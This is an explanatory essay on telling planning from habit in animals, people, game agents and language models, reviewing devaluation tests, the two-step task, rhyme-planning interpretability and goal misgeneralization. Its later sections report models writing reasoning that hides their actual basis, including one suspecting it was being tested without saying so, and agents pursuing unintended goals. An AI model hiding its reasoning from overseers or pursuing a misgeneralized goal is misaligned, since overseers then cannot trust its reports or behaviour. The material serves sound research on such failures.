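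The habit-forming effect of long training has been hard to reproduce in people. In one of de Wit and colleagues' experiments, volunteers pressed a foot pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist, and the researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Volunteers with 33 practice trials per signal were no more likely to keep pressing for that wrist than volunteers with two. Longer training also failed to produce habits in four other experiments. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that a related test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, also failed to detect habit formation.

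Some people keep responding for food they have just eaten their fill of, which researchers had taken as a sign of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected these people still wanted the food, perhaps for later. Their experiment used money instead, so earning the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most of the 107 participants then stopped responding for it. Those who continued had more often misunderstood the instructions or been less affected by the devaluation, and data from two earlier food experiments showed a similar link. A planner can therefore look like a habit learner if the devaluation fails to change what it values.

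An agent can also pass without planning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* analyzes an agent that stores, for each situation $s$, how much it expects to visit every other situation $s'$ later on. It stores the reward $R(s')$ separately and multiplies the two:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

Suppose the agent has learned that the north corridor leads to cheese and the south corridor to nuts. If cheese becomes worthless, $R$ changes and the agent goes south immediately, without simulating a walk down either corridor. But if someone swaps the two corridors' exits, $M$ is out of date until the agent walks them again. Devaluation therefore tests whether an agent knows what its actions lead to, while changing the route better tests whether it can work out new consequences.

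### A task with rare transitions

Devaluation gives only a few informative trials per animal. To get many more, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the two-step task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. The player first chooses action A or B. A leads to state *a* 70 percent of the time (a common transition) and to state *b* 30 percent of the time (a rare one). For B, the percentages are reversed. The player then makes a second choice in the state it reaches, and may win a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

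Suppose both actions and both states are worth 0.5 so far. The player chooses A, a rare transition leads to *b*, and the player wins a reward there.

- A habit learner credits the action it took. A rises to, say, 0.6 while B stays at 0.5, so it repeats A.
- A planner credits the state where it found the reward, so *b* rises to 0.6. It then works out where each action leads: A is worth $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53$, and B is worth $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$. It switches to B.

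Each kind of player therefore tends to respond differently to the previous trial:

| Previous trial | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

People's choices in Daw and colleagues' experiment reflected both influences.

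### How stored rules can pass as planning

Planning barely helps in this task. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the best habit learner won a reward on 55.8 percent of trials and the best planner on 55.7 percent. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found the same across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness. They then designed a version in which planning earns more reward, and people planned more in it. A player who looks habitual in the original task may therefore be able to plan but have no reason to.

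Akam and colleagues also simulated a version with higher stakes. Common transitions occur 80 percent of the time. One state gives a reward on 80 percent of visits and the other on 20 percent, and these reward probabilities swap from time to time. The planner won on 64.9 percent of trials and the habit learner on 59.4 percent. But the change also made the habit learner show the planner's pattern, although it ignored transitions when it updated its values.

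The reason is that rewards after rare transitions come disproportionately from trials on which the agent chose the worse action. The better action leads to such a reward only 4 percent of the time ($0.2 \times 0.2$), and the worse action 16 percent of the time ($0.2 \times 0.8$). When the agent chose the worse action, it usually had only a weak preference, so it was more likely to switch afterwards anyway. Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by accounting for the agent's tendency to repeat correct choices.

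That correction does not catch an agent with better stored rules. One of their simulated agents learned, without any look-ahead, to base each choice on where the last trial ended:

- After a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, choose A.
- After a reward in *b* or no reward in *a*, choose B.

In the worked trial, this agent also switches to B because it found a reward in *b*, though it never predicts where B leads. A longer record can distinguish it from a planner, because its choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's choices reflect several earlier trials.

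Another agent kept a running estimate of which state was better and had one stored action for each possibility. It won about as often as the planner, and its choices looked much like the planner's even in the longer record. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting a complete model of each agent to the choices, but this works only for agents that someone has thought to model.

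### Reversing the transitions

These stored rules work because A usually leads to *a*, and that never changes. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) removed that regularity in a task for mice. A mouse poked its nose into a top or bottom port, which led to a left or right port where it might get water. Occasionally, the port that had usually led left began to lead right. A rule such as "after water on the left, choose top" is therefore correct in some periods and wrong in others.

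The reversals also require a planner to keep learning where each port leads. A common transition confirms what it expected, so it tends to repeat a choice after a common transition, whether or not it got water. The combination of transition and reward, which identifies a planner in the original task, has less effect on its choices.

The 17 mice tended to repeat choices after rewards and after common transitions, but the interaction between reward and transition on the last trial had no clear effect. A test that looked only for that interaction, the original signature of planning, would have missed the planning. The best-fitting model combined planning and habit with forgetting and a tendency to repeat actions. The mice also adjusted somewhat faster when the transitions reversed than when the rewards did.

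An agent could still handle reversals with a stored rule. If either side can be better and the transitions can run either way, there are four main combinations. An agent that has practiced all of them could store one action for each and work out from recent trials which combination holds. As with the blocked corridor in the maze, a reversal separates planning from stored responses only if it is new to the agent.

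### Planners that look habitual

A planner may choose both actions at the start, as a single sequence, and carry them out whatever happens in between. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain how this can look like habit. If the sequence "left, left" passes through the unexpected state and still ends in a reward, the player may remember only that "left, left" paid off, and will start with left again. To tell the two apart, they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with scores from −5 to 5. They found that people both planned whole sequences and repeated single rewarded actions.

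A planner that misunderstands the task can also look habitual. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found that people's choices showed little or no habit when they were given more detailed instructions. According to the related article *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, people often misunderstand the two-stage task, and simulated planners with a wrong model of it can look like a mixture of planner and habit learner.

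The two-step task can miss planning that another test detects. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that patients with damage to one part of the frontal lobe searched less deeply in the board game Four-in-a-Row than people without the damage. The two-step task showed no difference between the groups and detected no planning in either, so it missed the look-ahead that the healthy players used in the board game.

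### What "model-free" means for a trained network

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained a network with memory on many episodes of a two-step task. The training was model-free, but the network's behavior matched the planner's pattern perfectly.

This does not prove that it looked ahead. The transitions were the same in every episode, and the only thing that changed was which state was better. The better state paid off 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, so a state that gave even one reward was very likely the better one. The stored rules in Akam and colleagues' simulations would have worked very well here, and the paper notes that their analysis allows other interpretations.

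"Model-free" describes how researchers trained this network, which might still plan when it chooses. Researchers found plans inside the Sokoban agents, which also had model-free training. However, Akam and colleagues' simulated agents produced the planner's pattern without any look-ahead. The pattern shows that a player takes the task's transitions into account, but the player may have learned to do so during training instead of looking ahead at each choice. The same caution applies to language models, including GPT-3, which showed the pattern in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), and those that *CogBench* (2024) scores with the task.

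Planning and habit also don't correspond neatly to two parts of an agent. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built an agent from two networks. A default network learns simple versions of the agent's usual behavior. A control network chooses the actions, but training penalizes it for departing from the default. On a two-step task with reversals, only carefully chosen settings produced a control network that planned and a default network that followed habit. Many other settings produced mixed patterns, and planning or habit could appear in either network.

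### Testing artificial agents

These designs are in one respect easier to apply to artificial agents, because an experimenter can copy an agent exactly, change something for one copy and compare the two. But the two-step task requires an agent that remembers earlier trials, so an agent with frozen weights, such as KataGo, could not do it if each trial were a separate game.

**Changing the goal.** *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a devaluation experiment for AI agents. Two identical copies of an agent would learn to earn rewards by responding to cues, one with brief training and the other with long training. The experimenter would then reduce the value of one reward to zero in a separate phase and test both copies without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber warn that behavior alone reveals little in such a simple task, so they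 would also silence the pathway from cue to response, if they could identify it. If the agent then stopped responding for the worthless reward, habit had been overriding its knowledge. If it continued, its knowledge of the outcomes was probably too weak to guide its behavior.

Many game-playing agents have no input for their goal. If the scoring changed, a planner whose value network still predicted wins under the old scoring would play as before, so it would look like a habit learner. A fair test needs a goal that the agent can perceive. Moskovitz and colleagues trained their two-network agent to walk to whichever of two places a signal indicated. The signal indicated one place more often than the other. The complete agent reached both, but when they removed the control network, the default network always went to the more frequent place regardless of the signal. The complete agent's success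 isn't evidence of look-ahead, though, because it had practiced both goals.

**Changing a rule.** *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested trained agents on 32 simplified variations of 17 Atari video games, so greater difficulty should not explain a drop in scores. Most agents' scores fell on most variations. SCoBots agents had the smallest overall drop, at 20 percent. Another type of agent, IMPALA, still scored above human level on average.

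Stored responses would explain such drops in performance, but a planner would also do worse if its learned model no longer fit the game. The strongest evidence for stored responses would be an agent that has an accurate model of the new rule and still plays by the old one.

**Blocking a route.** Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent planned a new route when the researchers added a wall. A similar change could clarify the results of *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025). Its agents search a large simulated landscape for food and water while avoiding predators, and they see only a small area around them. When the agents were tested in unfamiliar landscapes with their parameters frozen, they first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred patches where they had eaten less often.

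These direct returns can't be stored routes, since the landscapes were new, but the agent could still have remembered a location and headed straight for it. If an unfamiliar kind of obstacle blocked the direct way, an agent following that rule would get stuck, while a planner that could predict the obstacle's effect would go around. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also study the planning horizon by trying to predict an agent's later positions from its internal state. Successful prediction would not show that the agent had compared routes, because an agent following a habit has predictable future positions too.

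Another test is to give the agent more computation. Extra time helped the Sokoban agent, and a few dozen search visits protected KataGo from the passing trick. If more computation removes a failure, the agent probably stopped looking ahead too soon, but a failure that persists does not rule out planning.

An agent may do worse in rare positions because they are harder. To separate rarity from difficulty, an experimenter could choose pairs of chess positions in which a plain search must examine about the same number of moves to find the win, but only one position resembles those common in training. An agent that relies on stored responses should do worse in the unfamiliar position, while a planner that uses exact rules and sees the whole winning line should do equally well in both.

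A gap between the two matched cases doesn't rule out planning, however, because a planner may use a learned evaluation. David Wu's edited Go positions were in effect a matched comparison. KataGo misjudged the position when the loop was intact but not when it was broken, yet it was searching in the games it lost to this weakness.

### What each kind of agent should do

The table applies these tests to agents that have lost repeatedly for different reasons. It assumes that each change is new to the agent and that a planner can perceive it. "E" marks a prediction with some support from an experiment or simulation, and "R" marks one based on reasoning.

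| Test | Stored responses | Planner with a wrong evaluation | Planner with a short horizon | Planner overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the goal worthless | Keeps pursuing it (E) | Keeps pursuing it if it still values it (E) | Stops if the goal is within its horizon (R) | May keep pursuing it although look-ahead favors stopping (R) |
| Two-step task with reversals | Repeats a rewarded choice after either transition (E) | Tracks the transitions but heads for a state it overrates (R) | Passes if it sees two steps ahead (R) | Sometimes repeats a choice its look-ahead rejects (R) |
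| Change a rule | Plays as before (E) | Searches by the new rule but misjudges positions (E) | Adapts if the rule matters within its horizon (R) | Finds the new best move but may not play it (R) |
| Block the usual route | Gets stuck at the obstacle (R) | Goes around, perhaps by a poor route (R) | Goes around only once the obstacle is near (R) | Plans a way around but may not take it (R) |
| Allow more computation | No change (R) | Little change until the search reaches something it scores correctly (E) | Improves once it sees far enough (E) | Improves if look-ahead can outweigh the override (E) |
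| Match rare and common positions | Worse in rare ones (R) | Worse in rare ones it misjudges (E) | Equally good (R) | Worse where the right move is of an unusual kind (R) |

The experimental support comes from different agents. Support for the predictions about stored responses comes from Moskovitz and colleagues' default network, the habit learner that Akam and colleagues simulated with reversals, and KataGo's network without search, whose predictions did not change when the superko rule did. People who still wanted a supposedly worthless reward support one prediction about wrong evaluations, and KataGo with search supports the other three. The passing trick and the Sokoban agent support the prediction about short horizons, and Leela's forgotten puzzles support the one about overrides.

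Stored responses and a planner's wrong evaluation are the hardest causes to tell apart, because both can produce the same failures when the goal changes or a position is rare. Blocking a route should separate them, since a planner with an accurate map will at least avoid the obstacle.

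## Language models: evidence of planning and what their failures add

Researchers have run versions of two of these tests on language models. They changed the names in planning problems to make familiar problems look unfamiliar, and forced route-finding models to take detours. The results are harder to interpret than a Sokoban agent's because a language model can plan in its hidden computation or in the text it writes.

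### Hidden plans and written plans

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. It might look ahead within that computation, as Leela's network does, and it can reuse the results when it computes later tokens. It can also write out a plan, read it back and correct it before acting. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call the hidden kind implicit planning and the written kind explicit planning.

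Skeptics argue that a system that spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. Maar and colleagues reply that it could still do a simpler, heuristic kind of planning, much as people plan ahead when they speak.

If a model has to answer at once and gets a plan wrong, it may just have had too little computation, so the failure is weak evidence about what it could do with room to write. If it fails after writing thousands of words, that explanation is less plausible, and an observer can look in the text for the step that went wrong. But a failed written plan is hardly evidence about whether the model plans without writing the plan down. A model could choose a rhyme before it writes a line of verse and still be unable to work out in writing how to stack some blocks.

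### What current agents can do

Newer language models no longer fail in many of the ways that earlier ones were known for. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly generated planning tasks from eight domains, including Sokoban, truck deliveries and Blocksworld, in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best of three classical planners, which are programs built for such tasks. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

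Models have also finished long games that they previously could not. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed Pokémon FireRed from screenshots with minimal supporting software. Strands' own software helped Claude Opus 5 complete every level of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games designed so that people can solve all of them.

Language models are weaker at learning from repeated play. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played one card game up to 30 times. They had the rulebook and were encouraged to take notes, but their scores didn't improve and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21. This is evidence about learning rather than look-ahead, as it was when the old chess engines lost the same game twice.

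### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of hidden planning comes from a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have done this without planning, by writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

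The researchers broke the network's activations into features, patterns that each stand for a recognizable idea, and traced how they influenced one another. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Maar and colleagues recount that when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the words leading up to it.

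The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, making the change at any other position had no effect. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed planned words in the others, or the model may not always plan.

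This is planning in a weaker sense than Bush and colleagues'. The model has a target that influences the steps toward it. Two candidates were active at once, but nobody has shown that the model predicts how each line would turn out and compares the outcomes.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, also plans "rabbit" ahead of time. In its method, one copy of the model translates an activation into a written explanation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training favors explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. The explanations can still be wrong, and some mention details that were never in the text, so they are weaker evidence than changing a feature and watching the poem change.

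### When models plan and when they improvise

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for saying that a model is planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to output a particular later word, and that representation must also cause it to write words that prepare for the later one. Being able to predict a future word from a network's internal state does not establish planning. They give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

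Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models for planning with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that has planned the word "accountant" should write "an" first. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, did so in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed "an", while the two smallest always wrote "a". When the researchers removed the features for the planned word, models that had succeeded became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied those features by five in cases where models had failed, performance improved sharply.

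The smaller models' mistakes show that a failure can be misleading. In a similar task, models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". They had computed the later word but didn't use it to choose between "is" and "are".

Hanna and Ameisen found little planning when Qwen models wrote couplets. The models mostly wrote the second line without preparing for its end, then retrieved the stored rhyme sound as the end approached. When the researchers changed that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the words in the middle of the line did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

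Maar and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of a new first line. With this change, a second line that had ended "where true joy will sing" ended "bathed in a golden light" instead.

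Maar and colleagues then deleted the first line and the final word and had each model fill in the last word again. If a model had prepared for the rhyme, it should often produce the rhyming word without the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance, and changing the planned rhyme changed what they filled in. They conclude that implicit planning is universal among these models.

The teams may disagree partly because they changed different things. Hanna and Ameisen changed features for individual sounds, and their rule for finding those features missed some. Maar and colleagues' average could also include meaning, because words such as "light" and "night" are related in meaning as well as sound. A line that mentioned darkness and stars would make "night" easier to guess even if the model had not planned it.

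*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe and an intervention can give very different results. In larger models from three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Up to 63 percent of Gemma-3-27B's new lines ended in the other rhyme, but almost none of Qwen3-32B's or Llama-3.1-70B's did, although the probe had worked on them too. Those two models kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line. They might still have prepared for the rhyme, but not by using the information at the line break.

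Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, built a test to separate planning from improvising in any text. They find the features that lead to the next token, select those that also promote some later token, and suppress them. They count the model as planning only if suppression changes the next token and the tokens in between, and makes the later token disappear.

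Given the carrot line, the small model Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and showed no sign of planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. In programming, Nainani and colleagues could classify 24 of the 60 tasks the same model had solved. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11. In one task, the model wrote a comma because it was going to sort a list by its second column. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the upcoming "1", which selects that column, the model closed the bracket instead.

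The researchers gave the same 24 tasks to an earlier version of the model, from before it was trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one of the failures, it was planning toward both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong formula. It wrote the wrong formula, but when the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it produced the correct one. A competing plan caused this failure, so an observer would have been wrong to take it as a sign of improvising.

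### Planning problems with the names changed

The oldest way to test whether a language model plans or repeats familiar solutions is to rename the terms in a problem while keeping its structure. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, changes the relation "on" to "pred7" and the action "stack" to "act3". A planner that uses only the stated rules should do equally well with the new names, but a model that relies on what people usually write about stacking blocks should fail.

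Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in their 360 tasks with random strings:

| Solver | Solved with original names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-4.1's drop to zero is consistent with stored responses, but it had solved so few tasks that almost any added difficulty could have had the same effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drop is hard to explain by stored responses, unless the model recognized the original tasks despite the new names.

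The model's reasoning text shows that it recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, including Sokoban and Blocksworld, so it may have used what it knew about them. It never recognized the other four. If recognition explained its success, it should have done much worse on those when the names were random, but it solved 134 of their tasks with random names and 141 with the original ones. On the four domains it recognized, the total fell from 104 with the original names to 97 with random ones.

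Renaming can also make a problem harder for an agent that does plan. The word "stack" reminds a model what the action does, but with "act3" it has to return to the rules each time. If it misapplies a rule, it may still be planning, but with a mistaken understanding of the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the renamed tasks, sometimes up to its limit, which fits the idea that renaming made them harder.

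Misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with symbolic planning. With Qwen3-32B, the system found Blocksworld hardest when the original names were replaced with English words that had the wrong meaning. The model reasoned for longer with these names, and the system needed a larger reasoning budget to beat a rival system's 70 percent. Losing helpful names can't be the whole explanation, since gibberish removes them too. The wrong meanings apparently interfered, and more computation partly made up for it.

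Solving a renamed problem isn't conclusive evidence of look-ahead either. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and builds the required stacks from scratch. This strategy always works and doesn't require the model to compare many alternatives.

### Taxi routes with forced detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained language models only on taxi routes through Manhattan, each listing the starting point, the destination and the turns. A model trained on shortest routes found a shortest path for 97 percent of new trips. The researchers then replaced some of its turns with random legal ones. Its routes were still valid 69 percent of the time when 1 percent of turns were replaced, but only 8 percent of the time when 10 percent were.

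Another model, trained on random walks, was much more robust. Even with 75 percent of turns replaced, 74 percent of its routes were valid. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the models were far from having recovered the real map.

That conclusion was wrong for the random-walk model, which had an accurate map and was using it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) read the taxi's current location from the model's internal state with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. They also changed the stored location to a different intersection next to the destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they tested, the model then chose the correct turn for the new location in more than half of the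 trials.

The model sometimes lost track of the taxi's location. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. When a taxi had already driven a long way and was still far from its destination, the signal for its location weakened. The model could then mistake the taxi's intersection for another and choose a turn that was legal there instead of at the taxi's actual location. Training had included almost no situations like this, but forced detours produced many.

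Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the correct location after every move. In a severe detour test, this raised the model's success rate from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. The model had therefore failed partly because it lost track of its location, but more than a quarter of the trips still failed after the change.

The shortest-path model lacked a good map. The researchers could read its location reliably for only 12.7 percent of intersections, and it never succeeded in the same detour test. The other model also failed when forced off its routes, but because it lost track of its location. Counting invalid routes would not have been enough to tell these causes apart.

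Neither cause shows whether the models plan. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model also represents the direction of the destination. When they removed this representation, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. A model with both a map and the destination's direction can get back on course after a detour by always choosing a legal turn in roughly the right direction. It doesn't have to compare routes, so its recovery isn't evidence of look-ahead.

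### Loops in Pokémon and other long games

Pokémon takes a language model many thousands of steps, and early attempts often ended in loops. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes a Claude model that wrongly believed it had found its way through a cave. Another run got stuck in an endless loop because Claude didn't realize it had to talk to a character named Bill. In both cases, the model had a wrong or incomplete picture of the game, and a planner with the same picture could also have got stuck.

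Forgetting can have the same effect. *VideoGameBench* (2025) describes GPT-4o stuck at the exit of a laboratory in Pokémon Crystal. It had planned to leave and travel to another character's house, but it overwrote that goal in its saved notes, which then covered only how to get out of buildings. In the shooting game Doom II, agents walked back and forth between the starting area and the first corridor because they weren't keeping track of where they had been, although the level requires only two turns.

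Poor perception may also explain some failures. A model that doesn't recognize a door can't plan to go through it. In the discussion of *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a post from December 2025, a commenter compared how the model plays with how it programs and thought that vision was a big factor. Two months later, *Claude Plays Pokémon Opus 4.5 follow up* reported that events had made many of the post's conclusions out of date.

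An experimenter can separate the effects of the model and the surrounding software by changing one and keeping the other the same. The *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report does this for Pokémon Blue, where different Gemini models made very different progress with the same software. This shows that the model mattered, but not which of its abilities did. The software gave Gemini data from the game's memory, kept a map of explored squares, and replaced the record of the model's actions with a summary every 100 turns.

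Other successes are harder to interpret because the software around the model also changed. *Continual Harness* reports that people repeatedly improved Gemini's software before its Pokémon victories. The software around Claude also changed before it won, according to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokémon*. Some changes helped Claude, but others removed help it had been getting, including a second copy of Claude that tried to stop it from getting stuck. *On getting unstuck* attributes the win to gradual gains in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, as well as to better tools.

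Changing the software used with a model can make a large difference on its own. Strands Agents ran Claude Opus 5, which they describe as weaker than Fable 5, on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with additional software and without screenshots. Opus 5 completed every level, while Fable 5 had not solved all the puzzles without such software. A better model can't explain that improvement, but the software or the different input could.

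Better software can add look-ahead as well as repair memory and perception. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes software that keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model write code. With it, the model scored up to 97.4 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Some of the code the model wrote searched systematically through possible sequences of moves. An agent that looped without this software might therefore have lacked look-ahead, memory or both.

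A loop is weak evidence against planning unless someone has ruled out problems with memory, perception or missing knowledge. The most useful test would give the agent its exact position, a full record of where it has been and the rules it needs. If the loop stops, one of those problems probably caused it. If the agent still keeps walking into the same dead end, that is much stronger evidence that it isn't looking ahead.

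### Does a written plan cause the action?

Language models often write a plan before they act, but this doesn't prove that they plan, because a model may have chosen an answer first and then written reasoning that leads to it.

Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models toward wrong answers, and the models frequently wrote reasoning that justified those answers. Later work found the same in newer models trained to reason in writing. Maar and colleagues interpret this as hidden planning, in which the answer is the target, like the rhyme word in a poem, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. In such a case, the model's actual plan differs from the one it writes out.

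A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers found that one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum and another computed its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had probably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic.

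Written reasoning can also leave things out. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, Anthropic's translations of its activations suggested that 16 percent of the time Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this down.

Written plans can still affect what a model does. Qwen3-32B needed a larger reasoning budget to cope with misleading names, so the writing helped, even if only by providing extra computation. Notes in a long game can have a more direct effect, as GPT-4o's forgotten errand suggests.

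An experimenter could test whether a written plan affects what an agent does by editing the plan. Suppose an agent writes that it will take the north door, and the south door is just as good. If the agent usually goes south after the experimenter changes "north" to "south", the content of the plan affects the action. Bush and colleagues similarly changed their Sokoban agent's actions by writing arrows into its network. Replacing the plan with irrelevant text of the same length would show whether the agent only needed the extra computation.

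If the agent ignores an edit to its written plan, the plan may have had no influence, or the agent may have noticed the change and returned to its original choice. Failures are ambiguous in the same way. An agent that writes a good plan and then does something else may have a hidden plan that overrides the written one, may have misread the screen, or may never have used the written plan.

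## From planning to goals: what a model's failures say about its aims

A loss counts as a failure only if the agent was trying to win. KataGo's settings and training rules show what it was playing for, but a language model has no setting that specifies its aims. Whether the model looks ahead and what it is trying to achieve are separate questions, and a repeated failure can mislead an observer about both.

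### An agent that runs past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. A computer generated the levels, so memorizing a few of them didn't help, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

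If the agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end of each level, its repeated failure to collect the coins is not a mistake, though it looks like an absurd blind spot to someone who assumes the agent wants coins. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in unfamiliar conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent whose abilities had failed would have died or got stuck on the way.

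How often an agent gets the coin does not show whether the coin is its goal, because an agent that is only trying to run to the right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels where the coin had been moved, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The standard agent could have done better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

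Sometimes it isn't clear which behavior would be the failure. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward fits "go to yellow things" as well as "go to lines", so choosing the gem is an error only if the observer has already decided that the agent should go to lines.

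A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. This wasted time, but it would make sense if the agent had come to value keys in themselves.

None of these results shows whether the agents planned. An agent could run past the coin because it followed a stored rule such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way", or because it planned ahead with the right-hand end of the level as its goal. If it was planning, searching deeper would only make it reach that end more reliably. Different parts of an agent may also have different goals. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

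Langosco and colleagues argue that a competent agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one. An incompetent agent causes accidents, but one that has kept its abilities can use them to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn an idea of Daniel Dennett's into a formula. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming that behavior serves a given utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome. For a single decision among $k$ actions, it is

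$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac{1}{k}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(d\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual behavior, and $\pi_\beta$ is an imaginary agent that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible. At $\beta=0$ the imaginary agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The formula takes the prediction score at the $\beta$ that best predicts the real agent and subtracts the score of a pure guess.

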